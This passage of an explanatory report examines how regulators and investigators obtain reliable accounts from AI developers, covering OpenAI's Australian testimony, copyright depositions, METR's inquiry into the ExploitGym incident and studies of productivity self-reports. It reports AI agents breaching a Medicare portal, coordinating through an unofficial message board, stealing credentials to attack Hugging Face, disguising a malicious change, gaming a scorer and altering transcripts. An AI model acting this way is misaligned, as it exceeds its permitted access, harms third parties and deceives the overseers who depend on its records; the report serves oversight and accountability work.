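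The ban applies to every developer above the law's computing threshold, but the fine that Kodama and Chen describe applies only to large developers. The state attorney general has to bring the case, and would often need an insider's account to win it. If a developer announces that it "found no evidence" that a model had sandbagged its tests, but nobody looked for any, the statement is true but misleading. The published evaluation might not reveal this, but the staff who ran it would know, and SB 53's whistleblower clauses protect many of them if they report it.

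The ban gives developers a reason to word their claims carefully, which could make the claims more accurate or vaguer. It does not require developers to explain anything further when an outsider asks.

### OpenAI at the Australian parliament

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Later that month, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were called to appear before an Australian inquiry (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Called To Appear At Australian AI Probe*, 2026). Both companies declined to attend a separate Senate hearing on 1 October (The Straits Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing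 on October 1*, 2026).

OpenAI appeared before parliament's joint select committee on AI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to go and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer and former general counsel. A summons would have been hard to enforce against Altman in the United States. OpenAI released Kwon's opening statement in advance. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that he apologised for the models' access to government websites and for the company's response.

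Committee members asked why OpenAI had waited so long. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes Kwon's answer that "we wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting those affected. He said OpenAI had learned it was better to give notice even with partial information. He also agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

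A member also asked why nobody at OpenAI had contacted ministers directly. "I think people were thinking about this as a technical situation," Kwon replied, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said that they had wanted to reach their technical counterparts, and that this was "not good enough". His "I think" suggests that he was partly inferring his colleagues' reasons. The people who handled the notice could have given a first-hand account, but they would have had less authority to commit OpenAI to changes.

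Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected organisations at once, and said it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. He said OpenAI now monitored models in training in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet, and that this had allowed it to warn the New South Wales government of another breach within 48 hours. He also supported mandatory reporting of such incidents. The committee could check the date of the warning with the state government, but to know how well the alarm works, it would need records of the incidents the alarm had missed.

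Kwon also said that OpenAI had found no Australian incidents beyond those already public. The committee had little means of checking this. OpenAI was searching some 50 petabytes of data with its own AI models and about 7,000 specialised processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Both answers depend on what each company searched for and how it defined an unauthorised action.

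Seven weeks later the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that outsiders could compare with Kwon's account. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline:

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
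| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, see the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |

The documents are consistent with Kwon's testimony that OpenAI delayed and used a technical channel. They also show that Australian agencies took nine days after receiving the email to inform the prime minister's office, which the committee could not have learned from a company witness. But government emails cannot show what OpenAI's staff were investigating between 12 August and 10 September, or whether they needed those four weeks.

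OpenAI's email was more specific than Kwon's description to the committee, "not super-sophisticated". In it, OpenAI explained that the model had made the server carry out instructions without a password, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information, and offered supporting evidence to the agency's security staff. The staff could test the vulnerability themselves, which is a better check than asking an executive how serious it was.

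Australian parliamentary committees usually do not require witnesses to take an oath. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, however, parliament can treat false evidence as contempt and imprison the witness for up to six months. The same law stops courts from using the testimony to draw conclusions about the witness's conduct, so an executive can admit a mistake without giving an opponent evidence for a lawsuit. Anyone who sues OpenAI over the breach would have to prove the same facts from other sources.

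The exchanges above took place in public. Committees can also hear evidence in private, and disclosing that evidence without permission can be an offence. In a private session, a company can describe a security flaw without teaching others how to exploit it, but independent specialists cannot point out errors in its description.

### Depositions and training data in the copyright cases

Authors, newspapers and other publishers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using their work to train AI models. A federal court in New York is handling most of these cases together. In American lawsuits, each side can demand evidence from the other before trial, and these cases have produced some of the most detailed disputes over who can explain a developer's records.

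OpenAI let opposing lawyers search its training data under controlled conditions. In one group of cases, they had to use a secured computer with no internet connection at its San Francisco office. For the *New York Times* and the *Daily News*, OpenAI provided virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The newspapers said in November 2024 that their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased the work stored on one machine.

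OpenAI recovered much of this material, but the newspapers said the original file names and folder structure were gone. Without these, they could not use the material to work out where OpenAI had used their articles. They did not accuse OpenAI of acting deliberately. OpenAI disputed their account and blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested. The newspapers also argued that OpenAI was better placed to search its own data because it knew how its staff had organised the files.

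A party can obtain an explanation of such data by questioning the company in a deposition under Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The questioner first lists the topics, such as "the selection and deletion of book datasets". The two sides must discuss the list, and the company then designates one or more people to testify. These people need not have worked on the datasets, but they must learn what the company knows or can reasonably find out, so they cannot decline to answer just because they were not involved.

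The witness testifies under oath, normally for up to seven hours, while a court reporter records every word. The company's lawyer may object, but can tell the witness not to answer in only a few situations, chiefly to protect privilege. The opposing party can use the testimony against the company at trial. A designated witness often repeats what colleagues said in preparation meetings, which lawyers usually attend. A named engineer has first-hand knowledge, but only of what that engineer saw and still remembers, so parties often question both.

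OpenAI had downloaded books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a website of pirated books, and in 2022 it deleted two datasets made from them. The authors want to know why. If OpenAI knew that its copying was illegal, a jury could award up to $150,000 for each work, far more than for innocent infringement. OpenAI first said that it had deleted the datasets because it no longer used them. It later argued that its reasons were privileged because its lawyers had been involved.

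Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled largely for the authors on 24 November 2025. She found that most of the disputed Slack messages neither sought nor gave legal advice. OpenAI had also changed its position on whether "non-use" was a reason for the deletion and whether that reason was privileged. In her view, the company could not claim to have acted in good faith while withholding the evidence for that claim. She ordered it to hand over internal communications and let the authors' lawyers question its in-house lawyers.

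OpenAI disagreed and said it would appeal. The appeal would go first to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who can set aside a magistrate judge's order of this kind if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. OpenAI's objection has some merit, because companies would have a reason to explain less if mentioning a business reason always exposed the related legal advice. But the authors cannot learn from the training data why OpenAI deleted part of it. They need either messages from the time or accounts from the people who took part in the decision.

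### How lawyers and confidentiality shape the answers

Company lawyers usually prepare a witness by reviewing documents and practising likely questions. They advise the witness to answer only the question asked and not to guess. Not guessing makes testimony more accurate, since an engineer may not remember which of several similar checkpoints a test used. But an engineer who answers only the question asked will leave out remarks they might add in ordinary conversation, such as "you should look at the other runs too", and an investigator who does not know about those runs may never ask about them.

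A lawyer hired by the company represents the company, whose interests may differ from the employee's. American lawyers normally explain this before an internal interview, and add that the company can later decide to disclose what the employee says. Companies sometimes pay for an employee to have a separate lawyer. Many employees could not otherwise afford proper advice in a long investigation, but they may still hesitate to criticise the company that is paying for it.

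In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court explained why privilege covers communications between a company's lawyers and its ordinary staff. The drug maker Upjohn had asked employees around the world about possible bribes to foreign officials, and the tax authority wanted their answers. The Court protected the answers because lawyers cannot help a company obey the law unless staff tell them what happened. But privilege did not cover the underlying facts, and the tax authority could still question the employees itself.

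At an AI developer, the same protection could encourage engineers to speak frankly about a dangerous failure soon after it happens. But the investigator then has to repeat the interviews months later, when memories are weaker and the witnesses have had time to prepare. A company might also ask a law firm to commission its technical investigation, hoping to keep the findings secret.

Courts do not always let a company withhold an investigation report because its lawyers requested it. After hackers stole data from the bank Capital One in 2019, its law firm arranged for the security company Mandiant to investigate. A federal court ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway for business reasons. By the same reasoning, if a developer must prepare a root-cause analysis for a regulator, a lawyer's request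 for it would probably not be enough to keep it from an opponent in a lawsuit.

EU rules on privilege are narrower than American ones. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could read communications with a company's in-house lawyers, because these lawyers are less independent than outside ones. If the courts apply this rule to the AI Act, the Commission could obtain some messages that an American court would protect. EU courts also let a company refuse to answer a question if answering would mean admitting an infringement, though it must still supply facts and existing documents. An official would therefore do better to ask "which tests did you run before release?" than "why did you fail to test the model properly?"

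Developers have good reasons to require confidentiality agreements, since staff know about unreleased products, security weaknesses and users' private data. These agreements do not normally excuse an employee from answering a valid subpoena, but they can discourage informal conversations that would help investigators work out what to subpoena.

Courts also issue protective orders, which let a company restrict the sensitive files it hands over to the opposing side's lawyers and approved experts. These orders make judges more willing to require disclosure and companies less likely to fight over every file. They may also prevent an expert who has spent months learning to interpret OpenAI's training data from explaining it to a regulator. The regulator would then have to demand the data from OpenAI and ask its staff many of the same questions.

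## An investigation inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on agents powered by GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through an internal server, and some reached the internet, where they found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in an attack that broke into Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement only on 20 July and publicly accepted responsibility the next day.

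OpenAI then let three outside assessors examine what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt was chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth, and worked with about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied free model access, which METR valued at roughly $400,000.

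### The terms of the inquiry

On 29 July OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the design of ExploitGym contributed. Six resemble questions in a proposal METR had already published for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym.

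The agreement left out three topics from METR's proposal: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. A regulator would probably need insiders most on these topics, because the evidence is in training records and staff decisions, little of which appears in a week of agent transcripts.

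The investigators also depended on OpenAI for much of the evidence on the topics they could examine.

| What OpenAI did | What METR could do to check it |
|---|---|
| Set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July | Confirm that agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July; the reason for the start date was outside the inquiry |
| Selected the first 285 or so transcripts | Trace messages back to them, to see how much was missing |
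| Explained how its staff had built the datasets | Repeat some of the analysis and request broader data |
| Attested that the transcripts were unredacted | Look for signs of redaction; METR noticed none |
| Attested that METR was missing no critical step between 26 June and 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the server | Read the one transcript it had from before the replacement |
| Withheld the research model, saying that its own researchers had no access either | Nothing |
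| Kept the right to redact non-public information from the published report | State whether any redaction had removed something important |

OpenAI said it chose these dates because an agent first gained administrator access to the internal server on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The dates are reasonable for one attack, but they excluded two related events: agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. Nearly all the data METR received dated from 7 July or later.

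Lack of access to the model was a bigger obstacle to explaining the agents' behaviour. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on it. With access, the investigators could have repeated the test with solvable tasks, or with different instructions, to see whether the agents still broke out. OpenAI had a sensible security reason to lock the model away, since it had just helped to hack another company. OpenAI's technical report describes moving copies into restricted storage, so a regulator with the power to require the experiment could perhaps still have it done.

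### What OpenAI's researchers explained

METR asked to interview researchers who were investigating the attack. It used the interviews to learn how OpenAI had assembled the data and what its staff thought of the agents' behaviour. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This could explain why the agents acted on requests from others they had never encountered, but the effects of training were outside the investigation's scope, so METR could only report the remark.

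OpenAI later gave a fuller version of the same explanation. It trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes some of them generalised this habit to improvised channels during training. The researcher's remark was a good lead, although the confirmation came from the same company. An investigator free to follow it up would have asked for the reward records to see whether OpenAI had rewarded agents for using unofficial channels.

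In one case the investigators did most of the work themselves and used OpenAI's staff to check it. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these within the available time and computing power. METR instead used the moments when an agent happened to see the current time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times in between.

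To test this method, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from the times around it. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI then retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates agreed to within a few minutes, which helped to validate a timeline covering more than a thousand transcripts.

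The investigators relied more heavily on OpenAI's staff to decide what counted as a message. The storage area that agents used as their main message board held about 20 million entries. OpenAI gave METR the 1.2 million that began with the agents' usual message prefix. METR and an OpenAI researcher sampled the other 18.8 million together and concluded that they did not look like deliberate communication. The distinction mattered because most of the sampled entries still related to cheating on hacking tasks. METR could not go back to those entries on its own.

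### What changed between the visits

The investigators' first visit ran from the evening of 29 July to 31 July. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial copy of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 selected transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million message entries, which arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote part of their draft on site, and OpenAI sent it to the investigators' own accounts the next morning. They warned in the draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they did not know how OpenAI had built the datasets or how complete the data was.

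On 3 August METR proposed a much broader set of data, but offered to continue with what it had if it could clearly describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying the broader data would take substantially longer to assemble. It also invited the investigators back to ask how it had selected the existing data.

The answer, given on 5 and 6 August, was that staff had searched for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities the agents had exploited. This is a reasonable way to find agents that broke in, but it is likely to miss agents that planned, advised or recruited others without mentioning those terms.

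To estimate how much the selected transcripts missed, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and checked whether the agents that wrote them appeared in those transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and only three of these came from agents in the transcripts (20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 48%). The transcripts therefore probably covered less than half of the relevant activity.

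OpenAI then searched more thoroughly and identified the source of six of the 15 messages. The confidence interval for that share runs from about 16% to 68%, so the small sample could no longer show that most of the activity was missing from the selected transcripts. To settle the question, OpenAI drew 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that clearly concerned the attack, and traced a quarter of those to the selected transcripts. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. This finding deserves more trust than most statements a developer makes about its own records, because it showed that OpenAI's own first selection had left out most of the relevant activity.

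METR had already written in its second draft, on 7 August, that the transcripts seemed to contain a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI sent its comments, its own estimate and a new invitation on 12 August. METR replied with a list of what it would need to verify that a larger set was complete, and OpenAI agreed to provide most of it.

For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. They were the transcripts from the two models' ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the location of the main message board. The research model produced 1,074 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol produced 122. An outsider can understand this selection rule without knowing how the attack worked, and can see roughly which agents it would miss.

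The larger set changed the substance of the report. The investigators could now see which agents had written and read particular messages, and reconstruct the order of the large joint projects. They also found that they had misread "PHASEONE", which usually referred to an agent that had issued roughly a tenth of all work assignments on the board while it was active. The misreading had led them to overlook one of the main organisers.

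METR could not have forced OpenAI to provide the extra transcripts. Its draft probably helped persuade OpenAI, which would gain little from an independent report that described most of the evidence as missing. OpenAI may also have been able to provide more by then because its own investigation had progressed. METR learned how partial the first selection was by asking how staff had searched their records. An official with a subpoena, such as the one Alabama served on OpenAI that month, would need to ask the same question.

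### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

On the third visit, METR repeated its test on all of the approximately 1,300 transcripts. It drew 100 messages at random from those posted on the board between 7 and 13 July, leaving out fragments of files. An AI agent then searched the transcripts for the action that had written each message.

The agent found the action for 93 messages. For another six, METR believes the author was among the transcripts, although the action itself was missing or unclear. In some of these cases the transcript ended too early, or the agent's computing environment had restarted and erased part of the record. The search found no author for the one remaining message. (METR's detailed breakdown adds up to 101 messages, so it probably counts one of them twice.)

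A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty about the rest of the board. If the transcripts cover the authors of a share p of all the messages, the chance of tracing at least 99 out of 100 is

p^100 + 100 × p^99 × (1 − p)

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.953, so the test gives 95% confidence that the true share is at least 95.3%. The table shows the results of the same method for the exact actions and, for comparison, for a perfect score.

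| Result | 95% confidence interval | One-sided 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 (hypothetical) | 96.4% to 100% | 97.0% |
| 99 of 100: author among the transcripts | 94.6% to almost 100% | 95.3% |
| 93 of 100: exact action found | 86.1% to 97.1% | 87.3% |

METR concluded that agents in its dataset accounted for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since the lower bound is just above 95%. But OpenAI had selected the transcripts by a rule designed to catch every agent that used the board, which makes a high figure more plausible. METR also estimated that its transcripts captured a little over 90% of the activity, because many of them had small gaps. A separate calculation suggested that restarts had erased 3–4% of what the agents did after they found the board, which is consistent with this estimate.

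The result depends partly on how accurately the AI agent searched. METR would underestimate the coverage if the agent missed an author, and overestimate it if the agent matched a message to the wrong author. OpenAI's more thorough search of the earlier sample had found twice as many authors as METR's, so missed matches were a problem at that stage.

A more basic limitation is that METR drew all 100 messages from one message board, so messages sent through any other channel could not be sampled. Suppose the agents had exchanged 10,000 messages through a channel whose records OpenAI never supplied. METR's board contained about 63,000 messages, not counting files. If 99% of those were traceable and none of the other 10,000 were, only about 85% of all the messages would be traceable, but METR would still expect to trace 99 of the 100 it sampled.

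The 1,196 transcripts do not solve this problem, because OpenAI selected them by searching for mentions of the same board. An agent that used only another channel would be absent from both the sample and these transcripts. The earlier selection offers a partial check, because it includes about 100 transcripts that are not in the later set and that OpenAI chose by a different rule.

Agents had also set up a different board on the same server about five hours earlier, and some shared files through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the server. METR's understanding was consistent with this figure, but it had not investigated carefully. Its searches of the transcripts suggested that other channels carried only a small share of the relevant messages. METR had neither network logs nor direct access to OpenAI's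 systems, so it could not look for channels that nobody had mentioned.

The copy of the board may also have been imperfect. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained powerful access to the infrastructure that ran the server. METR thought the agents were unlikely to have deleted or edited messages, but could not rule it out. The 19 July break-in was outside the inquiry, so the investigators had no transcripts from it to check.

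### OpenAI's model as the investigators' assistant

The three investigators had six days to examine more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and could not read them all. They gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR read many messages and some transcript excerpts directly, but the GPT-5.6 Sol agents had usually chosen the excerpts. The estimate that 700 agents joined the attack comes from one of 12 searches that the model ran across all the transcripts. The investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of those searches.

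METR found several errors. One AI agent left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent made up differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain, and thinks a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the ones it found.

The investigators were also concerned that the model might be too charitable in interpreting agents' behaviour. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave it a harmless-looking description. The AI agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI agent reviewed the summary and wrote that the summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

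The investigators relied on OpenAI's staff for the records and on GPT-5.6 Sol to interpret them, even though that model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed any lies. Using a competitor's model would have avoided this conflict, but OpenAI would probably have objected to sending it confidential transcripts. Investigators could instead run a publicly downloadable model on OpenAI's computers, though it might make more mistakes. METR said that an inquiry of this size would have been impossible in the time available without AI assistance.

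### Redactions, drafting and criticism

OpenAI commented on METR's drafts four times in August. In response, METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 in the original wording, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the research model.

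The agreement gave METR some protection against misleading redactions. METR could describe the inquiry's scope and general terms, and could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an acceptable description of what was missing. METR stated that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR on this, because they cannot see the removed passages.

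METR also disclosed, as few assessors do publicly, that its work depends on good relations with developers. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but did not say which passages changed as a result.

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, criticised the inquiry's scope in the *New York Times*, although Redwood's chief scientist was one of the three investigators. Some commenters on an online forum also thought the team was too small for an event of this size, and that the period before 7 July mattered more than METR could show, because agents had already learned to coordinate by then. One argued that METR should have publicly withdrawn if OpenAI would not widen the scope.

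Other commenters argued that a report should not be called independent if the company under investigation can redact it, gives the analysts their tools and decides whether to invite them back. They also thought OpenAI would gain a reputation for openness without accepting full scrutiny. Some wanted a law requiring developers to let investigators in after serious incidents.

METR had answered part of this criticism in advance. It stood by its substantive claims and conclusions on the seven questions despite the pressures it had described. It also called OpenAI "very forthcoming" in answering questions and sharing more data, and said the exercise set a strong precedent. The record of the visits supports METR's account of the data sharing. OpenAI raised the number of transcripts from 80 to about 1,300 and helped show that its first selection was inadequate. But a developer can share ample evidence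 on the agreed questions while keeping more damaging ones off the list, and the critics were right that METR could not examine any questions that were left off. If METR had withdrawn, the public would have had little beyond the accounts of OpenAI and Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day METR published its own report. METR's inquiry had informed OpenAI's analysis, but METR did not see OpenAI's report beforehand and had no mandate to confirm its claims. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

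| | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, mostly from 7 July | 8 May to late July |
| Subject | The agents' actions, reasoning and collaboration | The break-ins, their causes in training, OpenAI's response and its planned fixes |
| Evidence | Records that OpenAI supplied, interviews, and public timelines | OpenAI's internal records, including training runs |
| Outside involvement | OpenAI commented on drafts and made redactions | Advisers engaged by OpenAI, including the security company CrowdStrike, to "validate key findings" |
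| Length | 91 pages | 37 pages |

OpenAI could describe human decisions that the investigators had no mandate to examine. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The server failed on 4 July, and OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. According to the report, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the message board's significance.

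OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. To find out why they did not, an investigator would need to question the on-call staff and their managers and compare their answers with messages from the time. The published account gives the company's conclusion about what its leaders understood, but does not identify those leaders or the messages that support the conclusion.

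OpenAI also reported that agents increasingly tried to probe their computing environment during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that its training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. An outside assessor would need the training transcripts and reward records to check either finding. The findings are more credible because they are unflattering to OpenAI, but the company also chose which training runs and examples to publish.

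The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI described the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, including at Hugging Face. Forlini quotes METR and Redwood as saying that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of finding each other. On this account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. The difference affects what OpenAI should fix. Hiding the answers more carefully would help if agents were looking for them, but would do little if agents already had the answers and wanted to deceive the scorer.

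METR also found that agents had altered small parts of at least 96 transcripts, but OpenAI said that no attempt it observed had affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. Both statements could be true if those logs were different from the ones METR received. An outsider cannot tell from the two reports whether they were, and would have to ask an engineer who knows how OpenAI records its agents' actions.

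Of the parties named, CrowdStrike provides the main check on OpenAI's wider account. The report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel", so OpenAI might claim legal privilege over CrowdStrike's working papers, as Capital One tried to do with Mandiant's report on the bank's data breach. METR's investigators published their methods, including known errors, which makes it easier for other researchers to judge their conclusions.

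Both reports leave out the exact instructions that OpenAI gave the agents. METR's investigators say only that OpenAI told the agents to use one specified vulnerability and warned them that other approaches would fail. Forlini notes that ExploitGym comes with standard instructions that developers can customise, and that OpenAI did not answer her question about this. An outsider would need the final wording from someone at OpenAI to judge how clearly the company had told its agents to stay within the test.

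## How accurate insiders' accounts have proved

An OpenAI employee could look up in a file the exact instructions that the company gave its agents, but not how much faster a team works because of AI, or whether a search found every incident. People close to the work can answer these last two questions honestly and still be wrong. Estimating how often this happens requires cases in which someone recorded an insider's account and then measured the same thing, or later found out what had happened.

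There are few public checks of how accurate insiders' accounts have been. Most come from METR, an outside assessor, and concern how much AI speeds up technical work. This matters to regulators because AI that speeds up its own development would leave them less time to respond to new risks.

### A trial with 16 programmers

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised controlled trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on open-source projects they knew well. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the design. The programmers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large jobs into pieces of an hour or two, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for. The programmers recorded their screens, reported the time they spent, and estimated how much time AI had saved them on the tasks where they could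 use it.

In a study reported by METR (2026), programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Even the low end of that interval is a slight slowdown, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between belief and measurement.

These programmers were good witnesses by most standards, since they were describing their own recent work and had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. But a programmer who finishes a task with AI can only guess how long it would have taken without it. The random draw produced two similar groups of tasks, which made a direct comparison possible.

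The slowdown result is out of date because the tools have changed a great deal since. The misjudgement is more relevant to investigators, although it comes from one small trial whose participants did not work for an AI developer.

### Why the follow-up failed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It recruited 57 programmers, including ten from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks.

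| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, ten returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include no effect. In February 2026 METR said it considered the new data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to join the trial for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably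 discouraged more people from taking part.

Such gaps hide the largest gains. Suppose all tasks were equally long and programmers held back one in five. If AI shortened the submitted tasks by 4% and would have halved the time for the others, the true average saving would be about 13%. Timing was also a problem because some participants ran several AI agents at once or did unrelated work while waiting for one to finish.

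METR still thinks that AI probably helped these programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this view on conversations with them, although its first trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

In a separate analysis, METR (2026) estimated time savings from transcripts of seven of its own staff working with coding agents. It measured the time they spent with AI by adding up the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message, then divided the estimated time the work would have taken without AI by this total. The resulting time-savings factors ranged from 1.5 to 13. With transcripts, METR did not have to rely on staff's memory of the time they had spent, but the time without AI was still a guess, because nobody had done the work that way.

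### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 relied partly on a staff survey to argue that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR found this argument inadequate in its May review, and noted that Anthropic's summary had counted one person's blank answer as a negative one.

The mistake could easily have been innocent, but it mattered more than it would have in a large survey. The staff surveys that Anthropic published with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, so each person made up more than 5% of the sample. Readers of the public report could not have found the error because they saw only a summary of the results.

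More broadly, METR thought the survey results were weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR had also found in its own research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It recommended improving the sample, answer options, and framing, and using other kinds of evidence that would reveal faster progress sooner. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

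METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, even though the survey was weak evidence for it.

Anthropic expected the estimates from a survey of 18 of its employees to fall once it had discussed them with the respondents, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026). An investigator who collects only written answers would miss such a correction.

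In a larger poll in March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees how much the model Mythos Preview increased their output, and the median answer was fourfold, according to The Decoder. Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower. It also counted code and found that its engineers were producing eight times as much per day as before they had coding agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

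Estimating research output from the code count requires interpretation. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that eight times more code implies that coding agents at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. To settle the point, an outsider would need to inspect the code or ask the engineers who maintain it.

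### Checking answers against each other

METR published a larger survey of its own in May 2026. It asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, how much AI improved their work, distinguishing speed from value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but the display may add little to the project. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. The median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question.

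METR asked about value in three ways so that it could compare the answers. It asked people how many months they would have needed to produce last month's value without AI, how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer roughly "half" to the third. The answers correlated moderately, but those to the first and third questions differed more than METR had expected.

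It also gave each response points for signs of carelessness, such as reporting working time that added up to 150% or more, or more experience with AI agents than with AI tools in general. It removed the ten worst of 359 responses. Only about a third of respondents had no points.

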